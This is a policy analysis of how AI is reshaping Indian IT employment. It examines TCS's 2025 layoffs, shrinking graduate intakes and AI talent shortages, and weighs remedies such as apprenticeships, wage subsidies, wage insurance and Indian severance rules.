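Global capability centres have started to do more of their own training. Business Standard's *Indian GCCs turn to AI upskilling, reskilling in bid to be 'future-proof'* (2026) describes the programme at Catalyst Brands India, the capability centre of an American retail group. Staff first move from knowing about AI to using it fluently, then work on tools for the whole company, and finally look for ways to reorganise the company's work around AI. Nirguna Tilwankar, the head of human resources, summarised the policy as "Reskill where there is adjacency; hire where there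 is scarcity."

She uses "adjacency" to mean that a worker's current skills are close to those the new job requires. The staffing firm Quess gives the example of a developer who builds the server side of applications in Java or Python. He can become an AI engineer by learning to connect a language model to other software, make it look up company documents before it answers, and link several AI steps into one process. Quess sees most movement among people who already have this kind of technical foundation. A manual tester or support agent has little of it, so a firm that strictly followed Tilwankar's rule would hire someone else.

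The Indian centre of Broadridge, an American financial technology company, trains its developers and operations staff in groups, with lessons designed for each type of job. It used to hire heavily from Infosys and TCS but now looks more to engineering companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia. If other centres change their hiring in the same way, people leaving the large IT firms will lose one of their best routes to a new job. Business Standard reports no figures on how many of the trainees changed jobs or how their pay changed.

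### Why TCS cut 12,000 jobs after its training drive

In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior grades. By then it had trained 550,000 people in basic AI skills and 100,000 in advanced ones, according to Upstox's *Why is TCS laying off 12,000 employees?* (2025). The 550,000 were about 90% of its 613,069 employees. Unless the cuts fell mainly on the other 10%, most of the people who lost their jobs had taken the basic training.

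K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, denied that the company was cutting jobs because AI had raised productivity. He blamed a "skill mismatch" and the company's failure to find suitable projects for some people. TCS used to run projects in stages, each with its own layer of managers. Clients now want small teams that work on one product alongside the client's managers, so TCS needs fewer project and programme managers without technical skills. Business Today's *TCS slashing jobs this year* (2025) adds that some junior staff who had gone a long time without a project would also lose their jobs.

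Sudeep Kunnumal, TCS's head of human resources, gave a slightly different explanation in October. Storyboard18's *TCS to 'release with care' mid-level staff* (2025) reports him saying that some people could not find "the right role based on their seniority". This is partly a problem of pay. A project manager with 15 years' experience might earn ₹200,000 a month, while someone with six months' experience in AI engineering might earn ₹90,000. Even if the manager retrained successfully, the usual pay for her new job would be less than half her current salary, so TCS would have to overpay her, cut her pay or let her go.

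TCS doesn't seem to have been short of money for retraining. The Wire's *TCS sheds nearly 20,000 jobs in Q2, surpassing its earlier layoff plan* reports a restructuring cost of ₹11.35 billion, linked to severance, for July to September 2025. That is about ₹1.9 million for each of the 6,000 people TCS had released by then, or ₹950,000 each if it covered all 12,000. That amount per person would have paid that manager's salary for five to nine months, long enough for most courses. TCS would still have had to find her a post after a course. The company offered to help people find work elsewhere and looked for openings in other Tata group companies.

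### How many people TCS let go

Rediff's *TCS slammed for 'downplaying large scale layoffs'; headcount falls by 19,755* (2025) reports that the union NITES (Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate) accused TCS of understating the layoffs. The company's own numbers allow a rough test of this claim. From July to September 2025, TCS hired 18,500 people, yet its headcount fell by 19,755, so about 38,000 people left. The table assumes that staff resigned at the average FY26 rate of 13.7% a year.

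| Reason for leaving | People |
|---|---|
| Released in the restructuring | about 6,000 |
| Resignations at the usual rate | about 21,000 |
| Unexplained | about 11,000 |
| Total | about 38,000 |

The unexplained departures could support the union's allegation that managers forced people to resign, reported in Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations*. But there are more innocent explanations. The 13.7% covers only voluntary departures in IT services, and back-office staff usually leave faster. News of the layoffs may also have prompted people to resign before anyone asked them to. The union also claimed that TCS had laid off 2,500 people in Pune without proper severance, which TCS called "inaccurate" and "purposefully mischievous", according to Jaswal (2025), in *TCS refutes NITES' 'mass layoff' charge, calls it 'mischievous' 'inaccurate'*.

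Free Press Journal's *TCS Let Go 30,000 Employees In Last 6 Months* reports that TCS released only about 1,800 more people between October and December. That brought the official total to roughly 7,800, while headcount had fallen by nearly 31,000 in six months. Some of the higher layoff counts may come from treating every departure as a dismissal. The distinction matters to workers because someone who resigns under pressure may get no severance or help finding a job.

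### Whether AI or over-hiring was to blame

Krishna, who presents a newsletter for the Indian brokerage Zerodha, offers the strongest alternative to the company's account. He argues that TCS, like other large IT firms, hired too many experienced people during the pandemic boom and then took on few graduates. India's seven largest IT firms ended up with about 490,000 employees who had 9 to 17 years' experience and only 460,000 with less than five. Bench staff, who are not assigned to client projects, accounted for nearly 10% of TCS's payroll costs. On this reading, the company had too many managers before AI could write much code, and it put off the layoffs for so long because cutting secure jobs would damage the Tata name.

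Competitors' hiring supports him. In the quarter when TCS's workforce shrank by almost 20,000 people, Infosys added 8,203, HCLTech 3,489 and Wipro 2,260. All four companies faced the same AI tools and shared many clients, so something particular to TCS must explain much of the difference. Krishna also argues that AI would probably have displaced beginners first. That argument is weaker, since recruiters now report layoffs among experienced testers and support staff too, but it fits project managers, whose work AI had hardly touched in 2025.

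Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) gives more weight to AI and to India's strained relations with the United States. The two accounts are compatible if AI gave clients another reason to want smaller teams with fewer managers. Krithivasan also denied that the company wanted higher margins. Its operating margin nevertheless rose 0.7 percentage points in FY26 to 25%, the highest in four years, while revenue fell 2.4% after adjusting for exchange rates. This margin includes savings from the layoffs but excludes one-off costs such as severance.

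Other critics focused on the training. Krishnadevan (2025), in *Indian IT's Trust Deficit Widens as TCS Wields the Axe*, contrasted TCS's years of boasting about how many people it had trained with its sudden inability to redeploy staff. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but a short AI course was never likely to turn a project manager into an engineer, and its failure to do so is a poor test of intensive retraining. TCS's management has acknowledged that some of the staff it trained, especially senior ones, could not move into new roles, according to Outlook Business' *TCS to Continue Job Cuts after Reducing Headcount by over 30,000*.

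### The plan for up to 8,900 AI engineers

A year after announcing the layoffs, Krithivasan said that 1% to 1.5% of TCS's staff could become forward-deployed engineers, who adapt AI tools to a client's business. Ishwarbharath and Suresh (2026), in *India's Tata Consultancy Services plans up to 8,900 AI deployment engineers*, calculate that this would be 5,900 to 8,900 people. Krithivasan did not tell them whether TCS would retrain its own staff or hire from outside. Stanciuc (2026), in *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers*, describes the plan as converting existing employees, which goes further than Krithivasan's reported words.

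Even at the upper figure, if all these jobs went to people among the 100,000 with advanced AI training, about 91,000 would still need other work that used their skills. Many will find it in ordinary projects, where AI is becoming part of the job. The plan also offers fewer jobs than the 12,000 TCS set out to cut, and they would mostly go to different people. Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, described the engineers as multi-skilled with deep expertise in one area, which rules out most managers without a technical background.

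Krithivasan argued that this work depends on "deep knowledge of the customer environment". Some of the managers TCS released must have had that knowledge after years with the same client. TCS might have kept some of it by pairing managers with young engineers, although the managers' salaries would still have been a problem. Mid-level engineers are better placed because they know both the client and the code. Krithivasan told PTI, the Indian news agency, that those willing to "unlearn and learn" have an advantage over graduates.

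TCS spends about $1 billion a year, or about $1,700 per employee, on developing talent and giving its staff access to AI. That includes recruiting specialists and providing AI tools, so the training budget per person is smaller. At $13,000 per person, the average for American programmes, retraining 8,900 people would cost $116 million, not counting billings lost during training. That is less than an eighth of what TCS already spends on talent and AI each year, so the company could afford to fill all the new posts by retraining its own mid-level staff. To see whether it does, one can check how many of the new engineers were doing a different job at TCS a year earlier.

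## Training new graduates and keeping AI specialists

The mid-level engineers whom TCS could retrain for its AI posts were hired as beginners and learned their clients' systems by doing routine coding and testing. AI now does much of that work. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately and can hope to hire experienced people from competitors later, but there will be too few to hire if the competitors have also stopped hiring beginners.

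### How beginners used to pay for their training

In the earlier staffing example, a junior costs the firm $15 an hour and the client pays $25. If she bills 1,800 hours a year, she brings in $18,000 more than she costs. A senior who spends five hours a week for 45 weeks checking her work gives up about $12,400 in billings. The firm still comes out about $5,600 ahead, so training her costs it nothing overall.

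If AI does half of her billable work and the client won't pay for those hours, she brings in $22,500 but still costs $27,000. Including the senior's time, the firm loses about $16,900 that year. It could recover the money by keeping her for several years, but a competitor may hire her first. The rates are invented, but any firm whose beginners lose billable hours faces the same problem.

In an employer survey described in ITPro's *Enterprises are cutting back on entry-level roles for AI*, nearly seven in ten respondents saw fewer chances for juniors to learn on the job, and 71% found it harder to recruit and train future leaders.

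AI may not be the only cause of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. HRCI's *Where the Pipeline Breaks* (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that attributes much of the rise to remote work, because firms find it harder to train people who aren't in the office. If that is right, an Indian firm can help its beginners cheaply by seating them next to senior staff.

### From a hiring cut to a shortage

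Suppose an industry hires 1,000 graduates every year, and a tenth of each group leaves annually. After five years 590 of a group remain, and after eight years 430. The industry therefore normally has about 2,030 people with five to eight years' experience. Suppose firms then halve their intake in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and go back to 1,000 in 2029.

| Year | People with 5–8 years' experience | Below normal |
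|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2,031 | 0% |
| 2031 | 1,735 | 15% |
| 2032 | 1,470 | 28% |
| 2033 | 1,231 | 39% |
| 2034 | 1,311 | 35% |
| 2035 | 1,576 | 22% |
| 2036 | 1,815 | 11% |

Nobody notices a gap for five years. It is widest in 2033, four years after normal hiring resumes. A firm that hires more graduates then must wait until 2038 for them to gain five years' experience. It can offer higher pay to other firms' staff, but that only moves the gap to another firm.

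The gap becomes a shortage only if clients still want the work. If AI lets the industry manage with 39% fewer experienced people by 2033, there will be no shortage. A firm that halves its graduate intake is betting on a reduction of roughly that size, whether or not its managers have done the calculation.

Large Indian firms probably won't feel a shortage of experienced workers before about 2029. Infosys hired 85,000 graduates in FY22, about 50,000 in FY23 and fewer than 12,000 in FY24. The FY22 group is reaching five years' experience about now, which may be one reason firms can lay off people at that level. The FY24 group will get there in FY29. Experts in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) say India could run short of experienced workers. They may well be right, but today's layoffs make it hard to persuade a firm to prepare.

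### How many graduates Indian firms hire

TCS made 25,000 offers to graduates for FY27. About 14,000 had joined by the end of June and another 10,000 by the end of September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*), so the year's planned intake is nearly complete. Infosys and Wipro together plan to hire another 27,500. TCS hired about 100,000 graduates in FY22, at the height of the pandemic boom, and the combined intake of TCS and Infosys is now about a quarter of its FY22 level.

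India's technical education regulator approved about 1.49 million undergraduate engineering places for 2024–25. Fewer people graduate, because some places stay empty and some students drop out. But even if only a million graduate, TCS, Infosys and Wipro together have room for about one in twenty of them.

Other employers take many of the rest. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports figures from the job site foundit showing that the IT industry's share of graduate hiring fell from 32% to 24%, while graduate hiring overall fell by 10% in a year. If both figures cover the same period, IT firms' hiring of graduates fell by about a third. Demand for technology occupations across all industries still rose by 10%, because banks, manufacturers, healthcare companies and capability centres were hiring. Hiring grew only for people with 7 to 10 years of experience,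 which suggests that employers prefer to hire people who already have experience. Job-site data mostly cover advertised posts, though, and the large IT firms recruit many graduates directly on campus.

Few observers expect hiring to return to its old levels. Aditya Jhaver of the rating agency Crisil thinks mass recruitment is over even if revenue growth climbs back above 10% (Sangeetha, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*, 2026). Companies are offering fewer conventional software jobs at the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's most selective engineering colleges, and recruiting more through internships (Business Standard, *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements*, 2026).

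### Diagnosing the missing first job

Rachel Lipson gives four possible reasons for weak youth hiring (skills, matching, demand and price), and each calls for a different remedy. Workshift reports that her 2026 paper finds the evidence on AI's role inconclusive. The signs in the table are suggestions for applying her four categories in India.

| Possible fault | What a planner would see | Remedy that fits |
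|---|---|---|
| Skills | Firms interview many graduates and reject most of them | Changed courses, apprenticeships |
| Matching | Posts stay open while qualified graduates search | Portfolios, internships |
| Demand | Few vacancies, whatever the applicants can do or will accept | More orders; training does little |
| Price | Firms would hire if beginners cost less to employ and train | Wage subsidies, shared training costs |

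India shows signs of all four. The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026) reports offers of up to ₹1.8 million a year, roughly five times the usual starting pay at large IT firms, which suggests that specialised skills are scarce. Fortune (2026) describes a PwC analysis of more than a billion job adverts, which found that junior posts in occupations exposed to AI increasingly require skills that people used to learn later in their careers. Technology jobs are moving to banks and hospitals, which suggests a matching problem, since a college that has sent its graduates to Infosys for 20 years may have no contacts there. Slow revenue growth points to weak demand.

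The price of beginners' work probably deserves more attention than it gets. AI has made a beginner's hours worth less to clients, and a better course can't restore what firms used to bill for them unless it lets graduates skip the beginner's stage. This supports Lipson's warning that training alone can't make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

### What France bought with its apprenticeships

France has tested the most ambitious remedy, subsidised apprenticeships. Apprentices spend at least a quarter of their time at a training centre. A 2018 law made it easier to open these centres, and from 2020 the state paid employers up to €8,000 for hiring almost any apprentice. According to *L'apprentissage en France*, a French treasury paper by Barde, Gantois and colleagues (2025), new contracts rose from 306,000 in 2017 to 879,000 in 2024, and the number of apprentices passed a million.

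The research institute OFCE (2026) estimates that apprenticeships cost the French public €24.1 billion in 2024, or 0.83% of GDP, which is about €23,000 per apprentice. Barde and colleagues, who leave out employers' payroll-tax relief, estimate €14,700 per apprentice in 2023, against €4,700 in Germany. Hiring subsidies explain much of the difference between the two countries, as French employers received about €4,200 per apprentice and German employers €76.

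Much of the money went to people who needed it least. Among those who left education in 2021 with a CAP, a basic vocational certificate, 63% of apprentices had a job 18 months later, compared with 36% of those who had studied full-time at school. The advantage was small for master's students. Yet apprenticeships at bachelor's and master's level grew by 415% between 2018 and 2024, while those up to school-leaving level grew by 76%. The advantage for CAP holders may also partly reflect which applicants employers chose, rather than the apprenticeship itself.

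La Grande Conversation (2026), a French policy review, credits the expansion with raising young people's labour-force participation by six percentage points. But apprentices count as employed, so part of that increase is automatic. The subsidy also gives firms a good reason to fill junior posts they needed anyway with apprentices. OFCE calculates that an apprentice on average pay costs the employer €705 a month, compared with €1,135 for an ordinary employee on the same gross wage.

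Most of the hiring in higher education continued after the government cut the subsidy. In early 2025 it lowered the payment from €6,000 to €5,000 for small and medium-sized firms and to €2,000 for large ones. New higher-education contracts fell by 7.7% that year, when the job market was also weakening, while those in secondary education barely changed. Removing the subsidy completely could have a much larger effect. Maurel and Mercier's parliamentary report, *Les conséquences de la diminution des dépenses publiques en faveur de l'apprentissage* (2026), also links the fall in apprentices to the cuts. By October 2026 that fall was pulling down total private employment, according to Boursorama's *Le recul de l'apprentissage pèse sur l'emploi salarié* (2026).

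An Indian engineering graduate resembles the French master's student more than the CAP holder, so a scheme modelled on France's would probably do most for Indian school-leavers and diploma holders. It should start with the modest subsidies that France ended up with, and it would need inspectors from the beginning. France's audit court has examined fraud and abuse in the apprenticeship system, and the sums at risk could run into billions of euros, according to Batiactu's *Fraudes et abus dans l'apprentissage* (2026).

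### Subsidising the first job

A wage subsidy lowers the price of a beginner without requiring a qualification. Its true cost depends on how many of the hires would have happened anyway:

cost per extra job = subsidy ÷ share of subsidised hires that are extra

If the government pays ₹100,000 per graduate hired and one in four of those hires would not have happened otherwise, each additional job costs ₹400,000, more than the usual starting pay of about ₹350,000 a year.

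India already has a broad hiring subsidy, which since August 2025 has paid employers up to ₹3,000 a month, for two years, for each worker they add. That is about a tenth of a new IT graduate's pay, so it would cover only a small part of the loss in the training example. Limiting the subsidy to additional workers reduces waste, but it also excludes a shrinking firm that replaces departing managers with graduates, even though such hiring would prevent a later shortage.

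Public money can instead pay for the training. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* uses the example of hospitals, where new doctors treat patients under supervision for several years. The American public insurance programme Medicare pays part of the cost. Software residents could maintain government systems or the computers of public hospitals, where no commercial client would object to a beginner. A residency addresses the poaching problem because the first employer no longer pays the whole cost of training someone who may leave.

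The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes subsidising any single group. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are now in greater demand than ever. A government that had subsidised them would have chosen the wrong people. The objection partly applies to India, where experienced testers are losing jobs too. A UK government snapshot of hiring also showed no collapse in entry-level posts relative to the market, although information-processing roles had weakened. A subsidy that ends automatically after two or three years would limit the cost of a wrong guess.

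### Simulated projects and changed courses

If clients no longer pay for practice, firms and colleges can create it. A firm can take a finished client project, remove the confidential data and put back some of the faults the team found. The trainee receives the client's original, vague request and the faulty code. She decides what to check, and a senior colleague compares her findings with the team's. One old project can serve hundreds of trainees, and the senior colleague spends time only on the review.

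There is little evidence on whether people develop judgement as quickly on simulated projects as on live work. A simulation can't reproduce a client who changes his mind, or knowing that a mistake will stop people getting their salaries. But it produces work an employer can look at, and portfolios worked well in the trial of women entering technology jobs, so simulated projects probably help most with matching people to jobs.

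Colleges could use the same material, but many will find it hard to mark. A committee of India's parliament reported in 2025 that more than a quarter of teaching posts at centrally funded universities and institutes were vacant, and ordinary private colleges are less attractive places to work. In 2024 the regulator lifted its limit on places at well-rated colleges, which let them expand their popular computing courses. Teachers with more students usually lecture more and comment less on each student's code.

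A student who enrols in 2026 will graduate in 2030, so a list of current AI tools is a poor basis for a syllabus. It is better to start with the exams, because students learn what the exam tests. A college could give students a program written by AI and ask them to find and explain its faults and decide which ones matter. Students could take part of the exam without AI. Many Indian engineering colleges must teach a state university's syllabus, so one university can change the exam for hundreds of colleges.

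Few graduates need to learn how to build models. In foundit's figures, AI-led roles made up 4% of entry-level hiring, up from about 1% a year earlier, and employers mostly wanted people to operate, check and improve AI systems. India also has a shortage of people who build AI systems, which is a separate problem.

### Counting AI specialists

A research scientist designs and trains new models. An AI engineer adapts an existing model, connects it to a client's data and keeps it running. Developers and analysts who use finished AI tools are a third group. Most disagreements about India's AI talent come from confusing the three.

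Nasscom's figure of 200,000 to 300,000 people with advanced AI training can't be compared with TCS's figure of more than 270,000, because TCS may have counted skills instead of people. A 2024 study by Deloitte and Nasscom used a broader definition and estimated India's AI talent at 600,000 to 650,000 people in 2022, rising to about 1.25 million by 2027.

The best-known forecast of demand comes from the consultancy Bain, which projected in March 2025 that India would have more than 2.3 million AI job openings by 2027 and only about 1.2 million people to fill them. Those openings would equal almost two-fifths of the technology industry's entire workforce, so the forecast makes sense only if it includes many other jobs in which people use AI.

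A rough estimate based on Nomura's forecast is much lower. Nomura expects AI work to grow from about 10% of the Indian firms' business to 15–20% by the end of FY28. If AI projects need as many people per rupee of revenue as other work, and the industry stays at 5.95 million workers, about 600,000 people do AI work now and 900,000 to 1.2 million will by March 2028, an increase of 300,000 to 600,000 in about a year and a half. The true number is probably smaller, since AI projects should need fewer people for the same revenue.

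Pay is a better sign of scarcity than forecasts are. In the survey that ITPro describes, 43% of employers reported a shortage of AI skills, and half were willing to pay specialists 25–100% more than comparable technical staff. In India, Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) found that demand for AI, cloud and security staff held up while total technology openings fell. These findings and HCLTech's offers to specialised graduates suggest a shortage of capable engineers, but one far smaller than a million people.

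### Emigration and American visas

India loses a far larger share of its researchers than of its engineers. The American think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and took the country of their first degree as their country of origin. In 2019 nearly all the Indian researchers in this group worked or studied abroad. By 2022 about a fifth were in India. The method misses people who don't publish, including most of the engineers IT firms want.

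Engineers more often leave on an H-1B, a US work visa that an employer has to request. About seven in ten approvals in the 2024 US fiscal year went to people born in India. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new request for a worker outside the United States. The order was initially set to last one year. A rule issued in December 2025 gave better-paid applicants higher odds in the lottery for new visas.

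These rules hold back ordinary engineers much more than top researchers. A first H-1B lasts up to three years, so the payment comes to about $33,000 a year. For an engineer earning $100,000, that adds a third to the cost of her salary, and most employers will look for someone else. For a researcher earning $500,000, it adds 7%. Many researchers avoid the payment because they go to America as students and change their visa there.

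As a result, India has more mid-level engineers at home but loses nearly as many of its best researchers as before. Indian exporters are also hurt, because they send staff to clients' offices to win and manage work. According to Dhruvaraj, TCS's finance chief said higher visa costs only partly explained the company's growing use of subcontractors.

### Capability centres, computing power and research posts

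When an engineer leaves TCS for an American bank's capability centre in Hyderabad, TCS loses her but India doesn't. She still pays Indian tax, and she may learn more because she works on the bank's own systems. The centres do make it harder for Indian firms to recover the cost of training engineers, who now have so many other places to work. Universities suffer more, because they need the same people as teachers and can't match the pay.

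Researchers need computers as well as colleagues. The Indian government approved ₹103.7 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and by late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 specialised processors at a subsidised rate of around ₹65 an hour. A research group that adapts a model on 64 of them for one week would pay about ₹700,000, which is about 19 months of a junior research fellow's basic stipend of ₹37,000 a month. In early 2024, Meta alone planned to own 350,000 processors of a leading type by the end of that year. This difference in computing power helps explain why ambitious students may find the most interesting work abroad.

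### Which of these shortages training can fix

Training can supply most of the AI engineers. Java and Python developers already do similar work, and in the earlier example, people who will build with AI train for 12 weeks. If a senior engineer spends half her time teaching and takes six groups of 15 colleagues over two years, she trains 90 people, so 300,000 new engineers would require about 3,300 such teachers. India's large firms can spare that many if they accept the lost billings. The main risk is that the best trainees leave for a competitor before the firm has recovered its costs.

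Workers can't get seven years' experience from a course. To have people with that experience in 2033, firms have to hire graduates in 2026 and give them work that teaches them something, even if no client will pay for it.

Researchers take the longest to train, and their training depends least on courses. A professor who supervises five doctoral students, each for five years, produces one new researcher a year, so training another 1,000 researchers a year would require about 1,000 more professors. India can't fill the professorships it has. Until it offers posts and computing power that compare with those abroad, much of the money it spends on training more researchers will benefit laboratories in other countries.

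## Supporting workers when retraining is not enough

Some laid-off workers would gain little even from an excellent course. If 1,000 laid-off testers in a city compete for 200 openings for business analysts, a course can change which testers get the jobs, but 800 will still be without one. Older workers may have too little time left before retirement to benefit. The tester in the earlier timetable needed 23 months after her layoff to recover what the course cost her, so a colleague laid off at 58 who retires at 60 would have only one month left to gain from it.

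For others, the fall in pay is too large for retraining to make up. A 30% gain like Year Up's would raise the pay of the retrained project manager in the earlier example from ₹90,000 a month to ₹117,000, still far below her old ₹200,000. All of these people need money while they look for work, and some need a wage supplement after they find it.

### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. From 2009 to 2022 the United States offered it to people aged 50 or over who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. The scheme paid half the difference for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total, and only to people whose new job paid $50,000 a year or less. The table shows what it paid to someone who used to earn $50,000.

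| New salary | Half the gap, per year | Total over two years | Income in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $47,500 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000, all in the first year | $40,000 |

The two-year payment period began when the worker found a job or when unemployment benefit ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find work therefore had about 18 months of payments left. This gave people a reason to look harder and to accept offers they might otherwise have refused.

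*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people on either side of the age limit, using records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. American disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change at age 50 among similar workers whose applications for trade assistance had been rejected.

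During the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. That was a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 earned in the same period by workers just too young to qualify.

Nearly all of the gain from wage insurance came from people returning to work about three months sooner. Their new pay was no lower, even though a subsidy might be expected to make people settle for worse jobs. Employers tend to make worse offers to people who have been out of work for longer, so returning sooner seems to have made up for being less choosy. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, so wage insurance doesn't replace a good sector programme, which helps people move into a new one.

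The scheme also saved the government money. Over four years, the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from extra tax and lower unemployment benefits, and spent roughly $3,100 on payments and administration. That result may not hold if the scheme is greatly expanded. Fewer than 0.3% of new benefit claimants were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. If everyone were eligible, employers could offer lower wages and let the insurance make up part of the difference, and insured jobseekers might take jobs that others would have filled.

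Results elsewhere were weaker. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap between workers' old and new wages for two years, but required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few collected anything. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that, so the same deadline would have excluded many of them. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and participation stayed low even after researchers told people about the scheme.

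In India, wage insurance that covered half the gap would pay ₹17,500 a month to the tester whose monthly salary fell from ₹75,000 to ₹40,000. If the total were capped in the same proportion as in the American program, at a fifth of her old annual salary, she would reach the ₹180,000 limit after ten months. The Indian government would also recover much less of the cost than the American government, because it pays her no unemployment benefit to save on and people on either salary generally owe no income tax.

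Wage insurance can also reduce the financial gain from retraining. The tester would earn ₹65,000 a month as an analyst, ₹25,000 more than in the ordinary job. Wage insurance would raise the tester's monthly income to ₹70,000 as an analyst and ₹57,500 in the ordinary job, halving the gain while the payments last. This is a good reason to restrict wage insurance to older workers, as the United States did, or to people who have no realistic course to take.

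### What happened to Trade Adjustment Assistance

The wage insurance was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which also offered free training and extended unemployment benefit. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Leibenluft, presents its history as a warning to anyone planning a similar programme for AI.

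Congress created the programme in 1962, but for more than six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers had entered the programme by 1981. The Reagan administration then cut benefits and judged applications more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. In 2009 Congress extended the programme to service workers for the first time and created the permanent wage insurance scheme. The whole programme lapsed in 2022.

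Most of the people the programme was meant for never received help. Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Many who qualified waited months or years, even though the programme was supposed to limit long gaps in employment.

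Studies of the people who did get help have reached conflicting results. The research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers and estimated in 2012 that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant. Its study covered four years, during a deep recession. In a 2018 paper, Benjamin Hyman used the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others. Workers who were assigned a lenient investigator and then trained gave up about $10,000 in income while studying, but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where courses were short.

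Hyman's estimate is more convincing, because which investigator handled a case has little to do with a worker's prospects. He also followed people for long enough to see benefits that came slowly. If he is right, the programme's main failure was that it reached so few people.

The rules for income support made this worse. To keep the extended benefit, which could last up to three years, a worker generally had to train. Congress had tightened this condition because many people were collecting the benefit without training. But a worker who found no good course had to take a poor one or lose the benefit, and many stayed out of the program. Leibenluft proposes providing income and training together, with wage insurance as the better option for older workers.

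### Why it is hard to prove that AI caused a layoff

To decide each application, investigators had to separate the effect of imports from that of new machines. They could demand confidential company records, but they still disagreed so much that the outcome depended partly on who handled the case.

AI would be harder to judge as a cause of job loss. TCS denied that productivity gains from AI caused its layoffs and blamed a skill mismatch, while others blamed over-hiring. When an American retailer replaces a Manila call centre with a chatbot, the centre can truthfully tell its staff that a client ended its contract. If a firm never hires a graduate because AI does the junior work, there is no layoff to investigate.

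Basing support on whether AI caused a layoff would also be unfair to workers. A highly paid programmer could get two years of support while a cleaner laid off when the same office closed got much less. Leibenluft therefore argues for raising support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those AI harms in unusual ways. If some targeting is unavoidable, he suggests automatic eligibility for everyone laid off from certain high-risk occupations. For an Indian planner, that could mean manual testers and first-line support agents. The rule would pay some people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but they need the money too.

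### Unemployment insurance and paid training leave

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a laid-off worker's pay for a limited time, whatever the reason for the layoff. Paid training leave lets an employee study while keeping her job and some or all of her salary. Which one helps more depends on whether the worker needs time to look for a job or to take a course.

Economists sometimes compare such policies by dividing what recipients gain by the net cost to the government, after changes in taxes and benefits. In estimates collected by Hyman and colleagues, unemployment insurance returns between $0.40 and $1 for each dollar, and the training in Trade Adjustment Assistance returned $2.70. The figure for unemployment insurance is lower partly because some people search less urgently for work when they receive benefits. But the benefit is meant to pay the rent while people search, and it does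 so even in a city with no vacancies.

American unemployment insurance leaves out millions of people in entry-level, part-time, self-employed and gig work, according to Equitable Growth. A companion article, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, finds that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. A country copying the American system would fail to cover many of the young workers whose hiring has fallen most.

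There is less evidence on training leave. The extended American benefit was a form of training leave for people already out of work, and Hyman's results suggest that paying people through a long course can be worthwhile. Paying employed people to take leave risks funding study that doesn't change their jobs. Austria ended its main scheme in 2025, after its audit court criticised how little study some participants had to do.

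The leave is most useful when the firm knows that a role will end. If the Bengaluru tester took her six-month course on half pay before her layoff, the leave would cost ₹225,000 in wages. She would avoid six months with no income, and she could apply for jobs while still employed.

### What a laid-off Indian technology worker receives

*The Industrial Relations Code, 2020* took effect in India on 21 November 2025. A firm that cuts the job of someone with at least a year's service must give a month's notice, or a month's wages instead, and 15 days' average pay for each year worked. If it recruits again within a year, it must give the people it dismissed the chance to return ahead of other applicants. Only factories, mines and plantations with 300 or more workers need the government's permission to cut jobs, so a software firm can cut them without it.

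The amounts are smaller than they look, because the Code counts mainly basic pay and cost-of-living allowances as wages. It leaves out house rent and other allowances unless they exceed half the total. The tester earns ₹75,000 a month, but her wages under the Code could be as low as ₹37,500. India Briefing's *Employee Compensation for Layoff and Retrenchment* (2026) also covers gratuity, a lump sum for long service that permanent staff normally earn after five years. The table shows her legal minimum after eight years.

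| Payment | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay instead of notice | One month's wages | ₹37,500 |
| Compensation | 15 days' pay for each year | ₹150,000 |
| Gratuity | 15 days' wages for each year, counting 26 days to a month | ₹173,000 |
| Re-skilling fund | 15 days' wages, once | ₹18,750 |
| Total | | about ₹379,000 |

The total is about five months of her old salary, but her retraining plan left her without pay for 11 months. Some employers give more. TCS's restructuring cost at least ₹950,000 per person, though many of those people were senior.

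She can also draw on her provident fund, the retirement account that she and her employer pay into each month. In October 2025 the fund's trustees agreed that members who lose their jobs could withdraw three-quarters of the balance at once and the rest after a year. This may be the largest sum available to her, but it is her own money, and whatever she spends while looking for work leaves her with less to retire on.

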